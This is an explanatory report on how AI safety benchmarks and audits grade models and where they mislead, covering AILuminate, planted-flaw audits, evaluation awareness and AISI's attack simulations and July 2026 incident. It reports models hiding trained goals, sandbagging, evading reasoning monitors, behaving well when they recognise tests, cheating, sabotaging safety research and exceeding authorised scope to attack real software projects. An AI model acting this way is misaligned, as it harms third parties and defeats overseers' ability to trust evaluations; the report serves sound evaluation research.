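Researchers can judge driverless cars by their crashes, but chatbots have no comparable record. If a chatbot explains how to make a weapon or encourages someone to harm himself, usually only the user knows. Researchers therefore use safety benchmarks, which turn a chatbot's answers into a score in four steps:

1. The testers send the chatbot a fixed set of prompts, many of which ask for something harmful.
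2. A grader, usually another AI model, judges each answer.
3. The testers calculate an average mark or a violation rate, which is the share of answers that broke the rules.
4. They convert the result into a grade or a place in a ranking.

Choices at any of these steps can change the result. For example, *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) awards one point for refusing a harmful request, half a point for a partial or evasive answer, and nothing for full compliance, so a chatbot that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect score.

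### How AILuminate sets its grades

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from the non-profit association MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which MLCommons still listed in mid-2026 with the same grading scale. The benchmark covers twelve hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and unqualified medical or financial advice. The official test uses 12,000 private prompts in each language, and developers can practise on another 12,000 public ones. Each test item consists of one prompt and one answer.

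Several language models grade the answers together. MLCommons keeps the details secret because a developer could otherwise use the same models to filter its system's answers, and get a perfect score without the system being perfectly safe.

The grade depends on how the tested system compares with a reference system:

ratio = violation rate of the tested system / violation rate of the reference system

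To set the reference rate, MLCommons finds the two best-scoring systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size) and relatively open weights. It then uses the worse of their two rates. The table shows which violation rates earn each grade with two different references:

| Grade | Rule | If the reference rate is 4% | If the reference rate is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
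| Very Good | Ratio up to 0.5 | Up to 2% | Up to 0.75% |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 2% to 6% | 0.75% to 2.25% |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to 3 | 6% to 12% | 2.25% to 4.5% |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 12% or more | 4.5% or more |

A system that breaks the rules in 3% of its answers, or 360 out of 12,000, gets a grade of Good against the first reference (a ratio of 0.75) and Fair against the second (a ratio of 2) for the same answers. A system can also improve and get a lower grade. If its violation rate fell from 3% to 2.4% while the reference rate fell from 4% to 1.5%, its grade would drop from Good to Fair.

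Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and so raise the standard, the opposite of the drift described earlier, in which each generation of a product could be slightly worse than the last. But only the top grade has a fixed limit, and systems at the time fell well short of it. The two systems that define the reference always get at least a Good overall, however often they break the rules, because one has a violation rate equal to the reference rate and the other's can't be higher. If the reference rate were 30%, a system with a violation rate of 14% would be graded Very Good.

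The grader also makes mistakes, which Ghosh and colleagues consider the largest source of error they have observed. They designed it to miss few violations, so it often flags harmless answers. They argue that this has much less effect on the grades because the grader makes the same mistakes with the reference system. However, this only partly solves the problem, because the grade depends on a ratio. Suppose the grader catches 90% of violations but also flags 2% of harmless answers:

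| | Tested system | Reference system | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 1% | 3% | 0.33 | Very Good |
| Measured violation rate | 2.9% | 4.6% | 0.62 | Good |

False alarms add nearly the same amount to both rates, which moves their ratio towards 1 and makes the systems look more alike than they are. With this grader, even a perfectly safe system would appear to break the rules 2% of the time, so it could not be rated Excellent.

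### Does any model meet Laudan's condition?

An overall grade combines all the hazards, so a system can do well overall even if it does worse than a rival on one of them. Laudan's condition doesn't allow this, since the winner must have failed nothing that a rival passed. *AcademiClaw* (2026) provides a suitable table for checking whether any model meets the condition. It covers six models working as agents, meaning that they carry out tasks with many steps instead of just answering questions. These are the safety scores of four of them, where higher is safer:

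| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 1 | 95.4 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 85.2 |
| Measure 2 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| Measure 3 | 84.6 | 71.0 | 83.8 | 31.6 |
| Measure 4 | 92.1 | 97.8 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| Measure 5 | 75.1 | 81.9 | 73.3 | 72.8 |
| Overall | 88.7 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 74.9 |

The models differ most on measure 3, which concerns whether an agent stays within the workspace it was given.

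If a higher score counts as passing a test that the rival failed, no model meets Laudan's condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the best overall score, but GPT-5.4 beats it on three of the five measures. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, nearly 14 points behind Sonnet overall, beats it on measure 4. No other model can meet the condition either, because Sonnet has the highest score of all six models on measure 3. Among Sonnet, Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, only two pairs have a model that wins on every measure: Sonnet beats Opus, and GPT-5.4 beats Gemini.

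So only an average produces a winner, and the winner depends on the weights. With equal weights, Sonnet gets 86.9 and GPT-5.4 gets 86.8. If measure 3 counted for 19% of the total instead of 20%, and the other measures shared the rest equally, GPT-5.4 would win. The published overall scores are not simple averages of the five measures, and they give Sonnet a slightly larger lead. The right weights depend on how much harm each kind of failure would do, which the scores don't show.

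Laudan wrote about passing and failing tests, though, so it might be fairer to set a pass mark. The result then depends on where we set it:

| Pass mark | Sonnet 4.6 passes | GPT-5.4 passes | Opus 4.6 passes | Gemini 3.1 Pro passes | Which of the four meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | All five | All five | All five | All but 3 | None |
| 75 | All five | All but 3 | All but 5 | 1, 2 and 4 | Sonnet 4.6 |
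| 80 | All but 5 | All but 3 | All but 5 | 1, 2 and 4 | None |
| 90 | 1 and 4 | 1, 2 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 4 | GPT-5.4 |

Laudan's condition was attractive partly because it ranks theories without anyone having to decide which tests matter more. With graded scores, someone has to choose a pass mark, and that choice can matter just as much as how the tests are weighted.

Other tables are similarly mixed. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that no model was best in every category of severe risk, and that a highly ranked model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, came last on manipulation. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) compares models with and without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The Claude models were among the leaders in both settings, but some others changed places. Qwen3-max's average violation rate rose from 0.33% without jailbreaks to 11.07%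 with them, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 3.33% to 1.73%.

A clear winner may still not be very good. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies, not their models, in six areas. Anthropic matches or beats every rival in all six and beats them all in four, so it meets Laudan's condition. But its overall grade is only C+, and its D+ in "existential safety" is the joint highest grade in that area.

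### Safety, filters and general ability

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live*. Both beat the other twelve models, but neither meets Laudan's condition because they tied with each other. Their scores came entirely from moderation filters, which blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. The test therefore measured how well the filters recognise these prompts and gave no evidence about how the models would answer them.

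In the English results of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Mistral Large gets a Fair through the developer's ordinary service and a Good with an added filter for its output. Both grades are useful if readers know which setup each one describes. The difference matters less to a customer who will always use the model with its filter, but it would matter a great deal if someone removed the filter or found a prompt that got past it.

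Psychologists have long faced the problem of whether a test measures what it is supposed to, which they call *construct validity*. They can't measure a trait such as conscientiousness directly, so they have to look for indirect signs that a test captures it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, distinguishes several kinds of validity. These three are especially relevant to safety scores:

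- *Content validity:* The test covers all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. AILuminate covers single questions from ordinary users, but not long conversations or expert attackers.
- *Convergent validity:* The results agree with those of other tests of the same thing. Two benchmarks for self-harm advice should rank models in roughly the same order.
- *Discriminant validity:* The results don't agree just as closely with tests of something else. A safety benchmark that ranks models in the same order as a mathematics exam may not be measuring safety.

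*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains how to check for the last two by looking at the correlations between many benchmarks. The simplest method is to assume that a few hidden factors produce the scores. With two factors, a model's score on a safety benchmark might be

score = a + b × safety + c × general ability + error

where a, b and c are constants for that benchmark. When we compare two models, a cancels out, but c does not. If c is large, a new model can beat an old one on the safety benchmark without being any safer, just because it is better at understanding questions and following instructions.

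*Safetywashing* (2024) investigated how common this is. It reduced each model's results on ordinary capability benchmarks to a single score, and then checked how closely various safety benchmarks followed that score. About half of them were closely tied to general capability and to the amount of computing power used in training. The relationship varied by subject:

| Correlation with general capability | Subjects of the safety benchmarks |
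|---|---|
| High | Alignment, supervision of advanced AI, truthfulness, resistance to a fixed set of attacks |
| Fairly low | Bias, resistance to attacks that adapt to the model, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) |
| Negative | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), usefulness for making weapons |

The title refers to the danger that companies will present ordinary AI progress as safety progress. These results are for 2024 models and benchmarks, so the proportion may be different now.

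*AcademiClaw* found only weak correlations between safety and task success, but this doesn't show that the problem has gone away. It calculated the correlations separately for each model, so they measure whether a model behaves more safely on the tasks it does well. *Safetywashing* tested whether more capable models get higher safety scores, and both findings could be true.

A safety score that correlates with capability can still be useful. A more capable model may really be more truthful, and its users benefit whatever the cause. The score is misleading only when taken as evidence that the developer worked harder on safety or that the model is safer in other ways. For example, knowing more chemistry might help a model give accurate advice about household cleaners, but it might also make the model more useful to someone building a weapon.

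Lack of ability can also raise a safety score. When Ghosh and colleagues tried out a test combining pictures and text, some open models seemed "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the question. Such a model could become more dangerous as its understanding improved, even if its developer changed nothing else.

### Choosing which results to publish

Even a valid test can mislead if developers choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by having people vote on their answers. Chatbot Arena let a few companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. In an experiment on the real Arena, submitting several versions could give a developer an advantage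 even when the versions were identical. Chatbot Arena doesn't measure safety, but a safety ranking could have the same problem.

This is the same error as examining thirty pupils who all guess and trusting whoever passes. The error is larger when the test is noisier. On average, the best-scoring of ten equally good versions has a measured violation rate about 1.5 standard errors below its true rate. If the true rate is 3%, the measured rate would fall only to about 2.8% with 12,000 prompts. But for a single hazard with 1,000 prompts, it would fall to about 2.2%, which could easily change the grade for that hazard.

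A larger test doesn't help if developers adapt their models to it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes research suggesting that a high place on Chatbot Arena may partly reflect such adaptation. AILuminate's private prompts make adaptation harder, and MLCommons forbids developers from tuning a system to refuse to discuss the test's topics. A company that advertises a grade must use the same model, instructions and safety features that MLCommons tested.

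Developers can also stay out of a comparison. On its page of French results, MLCommons names three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified but were left out because their providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be omitted. A provider has more reason to ask for this if it expects a bad grade, so readers may learn little from a system's place in the published list about how it compares with the missing ones.

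The safety results that developers publish often can't be compared. Stanford HAI found that nearly all the developers of seven leading models reported results on the same capability benchmarks, but few reported any on the shared benchmarks for safety and responsible use. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the safety benchmarks. The other companies also run internal tests, so the missing results don't mean they neglected safety. But without a shared test, nobody can tell whether one model passed what another failed.

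### The case for shared tests

The best argument for benchmarks such as AILuminate is that they let people compare models without depending on what each company decides to report. *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the Center for AI Safety, makes this argument for a similar project, which ranks models by their average score on six tests of high-risk behaviour. The Center runs all the tests itself, so it can offer "apples-to-apples comparisons".

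Such tests can reveal large differences. In the English AILuminate results, OLMo, an older model that MLCommons included as a control, got a Poor, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a Very Good. The grade definitions imply that OLMo broke the rules at least six times as often. This is useful to anyone choosing between the two, and it shows that not every model passes AILuminate.

A relative scale can also keep pressure on developers to improve. HELM Safety, another benchmark, has a fixed scale from 0 to 1. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on it, and suggests that the test may no longer distinguish well between the leading models. AILuminate's middle grades avoid this problem because the standard rises with the reference. A developer that wants to keep a grade of Good has to keep improving, and the grades for individual hazards show where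 to start.

MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists helping purchasers among AILuminate's purposes and reports that the AILuminate family of benchmarks has covered 109 models. In insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), Navrina Singh, the head of the AI governance company Credo AI and a member of the working group behind the benchmark, said that it lets organisations adopt AI "confidently and responsibly".

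MLCommons itself warns that a good grade means a system seems about as risky as the reference, or less so, not that it is free of risk. The page of French results says that the tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a weakness but a good one doesn't show that a model is safe. Whether such a test would catch a dangerous model is a separate question.

Even a bad grade is hard to interpret without the violation rate. A system that broke the rules 0.6% of the time would be graded Poor if the reference system broke them 0.2% of the time, but Very Good if the reference system broke them 4% of the time.

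Ghosh and colleagues intended the overall grade to help non-technical people answer questions such as "Should I buy this system?" To answer that, a buyer needs to know how often the system will fail and how much harm each failure would do. Suppose a company expects its customers to send 10,000 requests a year like those in the benchmark. If the reference rate is 4%, a Good system would give them between 200 and 600 answers that break the rules. If the reference rate is 1.5%, the range is 75 to 225. The grade is the same in both cases, even though the company might accept only the second range.

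## Would the test have caught an unsafe model?

A good safety score is evidence that a model is safe only if an unsafe model would probably have scored worse. Testers therefore need to know how often a model with a given flaw would pass. If such a model would pass 40% of the time, the claim that a passing model lacks the flaw has a severity of only 0.60, however badly other models did.

This calculation works only for a particular flaw, such as a tendency to break into computer systems without permission. Nobody can list every way a model might be unsafe, so the claim that it is safe in every respect has the same catch-all problem as a theory of gravity.

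### Planting a flaw and looking for it

A company can find out how often a home infection test misses an infection by trying the test on people known to be infected. AI researchers can do something similar by training a flaw into a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes such an audit, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to seek high marks from the system that grades it, rather than do what people wanted, and to conceal this aim. Three of four human teams discovered the hidden aim. This is encouraging, but four teams are very few. Even if auditors missed such flaws 75% of the time, at least three of four teams would succeed about 5% of the time.

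A later audit went less well. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, tried ten methods of detecting models that deliberately do badly on tests of ability. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, prompting these models and reading their replies was not enough to identify them.

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 flawed models to practise auditing on, by training each of 14 behaviours into a Llama model in four different ways. Some agree with users who are wrong, for example, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An automated auditor, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

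| Audit | Found the behaviour | Missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only, all models | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Conversation plus the best extra tool, all models | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Average over all tools, easiest group of models | 51.3% | 48.7% |
| Average over all tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% | 77.8% |

The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the hardest from sample conversations, followed by training that penalised confessions.

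The auditor's success also depended on the model's behaviour. It reliably noticed models that flattered everyone, but rarely those that reserved uncritical praise for Anthropic researchers. A tool that makes a model write typical user messages revealed this favouritism in 29 of 32 audits, because the users in those messages claimed to work at Anthropic.

Real audits could be harder than this. The auditor knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the models' narrow training may leave traces that make planted flaws easier to find than natural ones. But a more capable auditor with more time would probably do better. The benchmark has no unflawed models, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

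A detection rate may not hold for the next model either. The news site Forkast reports a test in which researchers prompted models to evade oversight and a monitor tried to catch them by reading only their written reasoning. The monitor caught nearly every case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who relied on the Sol result when monitoring Astra would have missed most cases.

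Researchers can also only plant flaws they have thought of. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI describes detecting failures unseen in earlier models as an "urgent and open technical question".

### Three tests with one blind spot

Running several weak tests catches more flawed models than running one only if the tests don't all miss the same models. If a flawed model passes each of three tests 40% of the time, and the tests err independently, it will pass all three only 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. But if the same flawed models pass every test, the figure is still 40%. It can't be higher, because a model that passes all three must pass the first.

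Partial overlap is nearly as bad. Suppose 30% of flaws escape every test, and each test misses one in seven of the rest. Each test still misses 40% overall (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7), but a flawed model passes all three about 30.2% of the time. Adding more tests of the same kind cannot bring this below 30%.

The audits in *AuditBench* show how much the choice of a second test matters. In some of them, the auditor could read summaries of conversations produced by Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through many invented situations. These summaries helped the auditor find models that defer to users, but made it worse at finding models that withhold information to protect animals. The first two rows below come from 64 audits of each behaviour. The other rows assume that errors in repeated audits for the same behaviour are independent.

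| Audits | Miss the concern for animals | Miss the deference to users | Average missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by conversation | 6% | 73% | 40% |
| One with Petri | 42% | 36% | 39% |
| Two by conversation | 0.4% | 54% | 27% |
| One of each | 3% | 26% | 15% |

The two kinds of audit are about equally good on average, but using one of each misses far fewer flaws than auditing by conversation twice, because the second conversation mostly finds the same flaws as the first.

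Using a variety of tools may help less with the hardest group of models. On these models, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the auditor worse. The averages don't show whether the tools missed the same models, but they give little reason to expect that combining the tools would solve the problem.

### When a model recognises the test

Even very different tests can all fail to catch an unsafe model if it can tell when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The model can pass them by behaving well whenever it recognises a test.

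Researchers usually look for evaluation awareness in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering or acting. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Apollo has since tested newer OpenAI models. Forkast reports that a version of GPT-5.5 mentioned being tested for alignment in 43% of samples, and Sol did so in 16%. It also reports that Astra showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when set to reason at length.

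Sol's lower figure doesn't prove that it recognised fewer tests, because it may just have mentioned them less often. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in its safety documentation for Astra, where its measure of a model's reasoning about how people grade or monitor it covers only what the model writes down.

A model may recognise tests much more often than it mentions them in its reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's tests of eight models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, so the true rate of recognition during the runs could lie anywhere between the two.

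Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 5% of the runs in which it doesn't recognise a test, and never in the others. Its chance of a perfect record depends on how often it recognises the test:

| Share of runs in which it recognises the test | Perfect record over 100 runs | Perfect record over 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| Half | 8% | Almost 0 |
| 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

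If a model often recognises that it is being tested, more runs can make up for this, as long as it sometimes fails to notice. More runs don't help if something in the setup always reveals the test. A tester who sees only a perfect record can't tell which situation she is in.

### Sol and Astra in simulation

AISI's results for Sol and Astra show that a model can do much better than a rival and still do badly. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave the models security exercises, each with a list of systems they were allowed to attack. They counted how often a model went beyond the list and tried to put malicious code into unrelated software. They wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times. Other AI models simulated everything, so nobody was harmed.

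Astra attempted such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced fewer scenarios. Sol was clearly better than Astra, but an organisation that ran 1,000 exercises like these with Sol could still expect about 63 attempted attacks.

Ordinary use would probably produce far fewer attempted attacks, because Souly and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour and switched off the filters that OpenAI normally uses to block it. The wording of the instructions also mattered. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early tests, it attempted an attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, it attempted one in 4 of 49.

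Some of the difference between the models could come from a difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. So Sol may be partly "safe by accident", like the open models mentioned earlier.

Another possible explanation is that Astra treated the exercise as unreal. In the later study, Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs Astra wrote that its results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than usual, but one that thinks its targets are imaginary may behave worse, so a failed test can be misleading too.

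AISI's researchers give good reasons not to dismiss Astra's result. Astra broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real, and it sometimes attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real. Its evidence that the exercise was fake was also sometimes wrong. It once claimed that a 64-character string had only 63 characters and took this as a sign of fabrication.

### What a score of zero can hide

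Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same kind of simulation with eight models. They also recorded the main reason each model wrote down when it stopped short of an attack:

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
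| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no workable way to attack, so it might well have gone ahead if attacking had been easier. The score doesn't show this difference, although the reasons are the models' own accounts and may not be the real ones.

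The recent Anthropic models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also identified the exercise as an alignment test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. A model would get a low score here whether it had become safer or just better at recognising tests, so the score gives little evidence for one explanation over the other. To separate them, testers would need exercises that the newer models don't recognise, so AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic.

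### The incident of July 2026

AISI also has results from outside a simulation, which it collected by accident. In July 2026 it was testing seven models on security exercises, with access to the real internet and the developers' filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

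Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and Sol took 2, but they had different numbers of runs:

| | Mythos 5 | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 |
| Unauthorised actions | 17 | 2 |
| Runs with at least one such action | 9 (21%) | 1 (3%) |

Runs are a better basis for comparison than actions, since a single run can contain many connected actions. If the two models had been equally prone to this behaviour and the runs independent, Mythos 5 would have accounted for fewer than nine of the ten bad runs about 98% of the time. So the claim that Mythos 5 is worse would have a severity of 0.98. However, AISI found that some agents used accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left behind. The nine runs are therefore not independent, and the true severity is lower.

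There is much less evidence that Sol is safe. It had one bad run in 35, and even if those runs were independent, its true rate of bad runs could be as high as about 13%, at the 95% level used earlier for smoke alarms. Sol did better than Mythos 5 here and better than Astra in the simulation, but neither result shows that Sol takes such actions only rarely.

AISI accepts that its setup contributed to the incident. Some of the instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, and OpenAI notes that AISI hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet. This makes the rates a poor guide to other settings. But the setup doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI found that agents sometimes acted this way even when they had the information they needed.

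In the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, but they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend taking bad behaviour in simulations seriously even when a model writes that nothing around it is real, since it may write the same thing when its surroundings are real.

### Asking the model and watching it act

Asking Mythos 5 about the attack might not have revealed the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July situation in a simulation and gave the model increasing evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With enough evidence, the model usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm someone. But when they let it continue the task, it went on with the attack in every run they observed. Even after they added an explicit instruction not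 to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 would probably have passed a test that only asked questions. This is a problem for benchmarks that grade single answers when people use them to judge how a model will behave during a long task. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they had said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models.

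GPT-5.5 was among the six models that attacked, although it had scored a perfect 0% in the 100 scenarios. The recreated incident began with the model about to attack, past the obstacles that usually stopped GPT-5.5. Anyone who relied on its score wouldn't have known that it would attack from that point. Opus 5.5 was the only model that didn't attack in either experiment, but the researchers think its awareness of being tested may partly explain that too.

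### Tests that rank the models in opposite orders

Astra behaved more safely than Sol in OpenAI's own tests. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its authority when faced with a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. It also found Astra much less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in realistic office and browsing environments.

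Neither model therefore meets Laudan's condition against the other, since each did better than the other on a test. Other AISI results conflict in the same way. In April 2026, AISI tested whether models would continue sabotaging safety research. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, more than Sonnet 4.6 (4%) or Opus 4.6 (3%), while Opus 4.7 never did. But in an AISI study of cheating on security tests, reported by The Decoder, Mythos Preview cheated least of five models, in 7.8% of runs, compared with 9.1% for Opus 4.7 and 12.6% for Sol.

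The two results for Astra are hard to reconcile. OpenAI may have stated the limits of the task more clearly, which could matter because a single sentence made a large difference in AISI's exercises. Or Astra may have recognised that OpenAI's test was a test, or broken the rules in AISI's only because it thought the targets were fake. OpenAI's test missed a serious flaw if Astra would behave in real use as it did for AISI; otherwise, AISI's test raised a false alarm.

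Researchers could help settle which test to trust by training one set of models to exceed their authority and another to respect it, then putting both sets through each test. OpenAI's 0% would be much stronger evidence if the first set nearly always failed its test than if many of those models also scored 0%.

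## Being no worse than another model as a reason to release

While researchers work out which safety tests to trust, developers still have to decide which models to release. One way to decide is to compare a new model with one that people already use. Suppose a company wants to release model M, and reference model R has been on the market for a year. The company might argue:

1. *Comparison:* M does no worse than R on the relevant safety tests.
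2. *Coverage:* The tests cover every way in which M could be more dangerous than R.
3. *Reference:* R's risk is acceptable.

The conclusion is that M's risk is acceptable too. This follows if the premises are true and people will use M as they use R. But the third premise is about R alone, so the company can't establish it by comparing R with M.

### Where the argument can fail

*Coverage* is usually the hardest premise to support. Suppose M can work unattended for hours and R can't, and the company's tests, which it wrote for R, consist of short tasks. The true rates of serious failure might be:

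| Serious failures per million tasks | R | M |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds that the tests cover | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Kinds that the tests miss | 0.5 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 3.75 |

M fails half as often as R on the tests but nearly twice as often in use. The company may have a fair idea of R's total failure rate, because a year of use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but it has no such record for M.

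*Reference* is easy to assume because people have got used to R. But a year without a disaster is poor evidence about the risk of rare ones. If R had a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year, there would still be a 90% chance of none in its first year. The claim that the yearly chance is below 10% therefore has a severity of only 0.10.

The argument can also fail because "risk" may mean the risk per task or the total risk. If R fails seriously twice per million tasks and people give it 100 million tasks a year, it causes 200 serious failures a year. Suppose M fails half as often. If it replaces R on the same number of tasks, the total drops to 100. But if M is so useful that people give it 500 million tasks a year, the total rises to 500.

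### Reference models in the EU Code of Practice

European regulation uses a version of this argument. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments that developers of the most capable models can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They cover "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control over a model. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" on one of these risks, its developer can skip some of the outside scrutiny for that risk.

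A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment, its developer judged the risk acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer relying on it has enough insight into its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

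The Code assumes that developers have this insight into their own models and into any other model for which they have all the information needed for a full assessment, including its parameters. In practice, a developer will usually pick one of its own models, because it is unlikely to know enough about a competitor's closed model.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- Its developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
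- It scores no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on all the relevant benchmarks, which must be light and at least state of the art.
- There are no known differences that could foreseeably make it materially riskier, and no other reasonable grounds to think it is.

The new model must score *no higher* than R because these benchmarks measure what a model can do rather than how safely it behaves. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* specifies that they cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. A model with less knowledge of pathogens than R is unlikely to be more useful to someone making a biological weapon.

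Like Laudan's condition, this one applies to every test separately, so a low score on one benchmark can't make up for a high score on another. But the new model may match the reference on all of them, and the developer may disregard a small gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.

Equal scores are weak evidence that M is no more capable than R. Suppose both get 60% on a benchmark of 500 questions. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 3.1 percentage points. The claim that M is no more capable than R has a severity of 0.50, because a model very slightly more capable than R would score the same as R or lower about half the time. For a severity of 0.95, M would have to score about 5 points lower than R. Samwald and colleagues tell developers to allow "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error,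 but they don't say how wide.

Capability benchmarks are also less informative about loss of control, which depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. A less capable model might be more inclined to exceed its authority. The Code deals with this mainly through the condition about known differences, but a developer who hasn't looked for differences won't know of any. The developer must still run its own evaluations of the model's tendencies and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

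The Code does not treat the comparison as a sufficient reason for release. As artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out, a developer may proceed only if it determines that the new model's own risks are acceptable. The comparison exempts it from other duties:

- It doesn't need independent evaluators to test the model for that risk.
- It doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release.
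- It doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report.
- It doesn't have to update the report every six months, provided the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

This is a much better use of a comparison than the argument above, since nobody can examine every model equally closely. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the Code, gives the example of a company that trains models called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, repeating all the work for Sonnet might add little. But independent evaluators are most likely to notice a difference that the developer has missed, so exempting a model from their tests because no differences are known removes one of the best ways of finding them.

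A reference model from before July 2025 may never have had a full assessment. This loophole is limited because a new model can't qualify for the exemption if it scores appreciably higher than its reference. A developer couldn't use a model from 2024 to exempt a far more capable one from 2026.

The Code also appears to prevent much of the drift described earlier, in which each generation becomes the standard for the next. A new model that skipped the independent tests has not completed the full assessment, so it presumably can't become a reference model itself, and its successor would have to be compared with the original.

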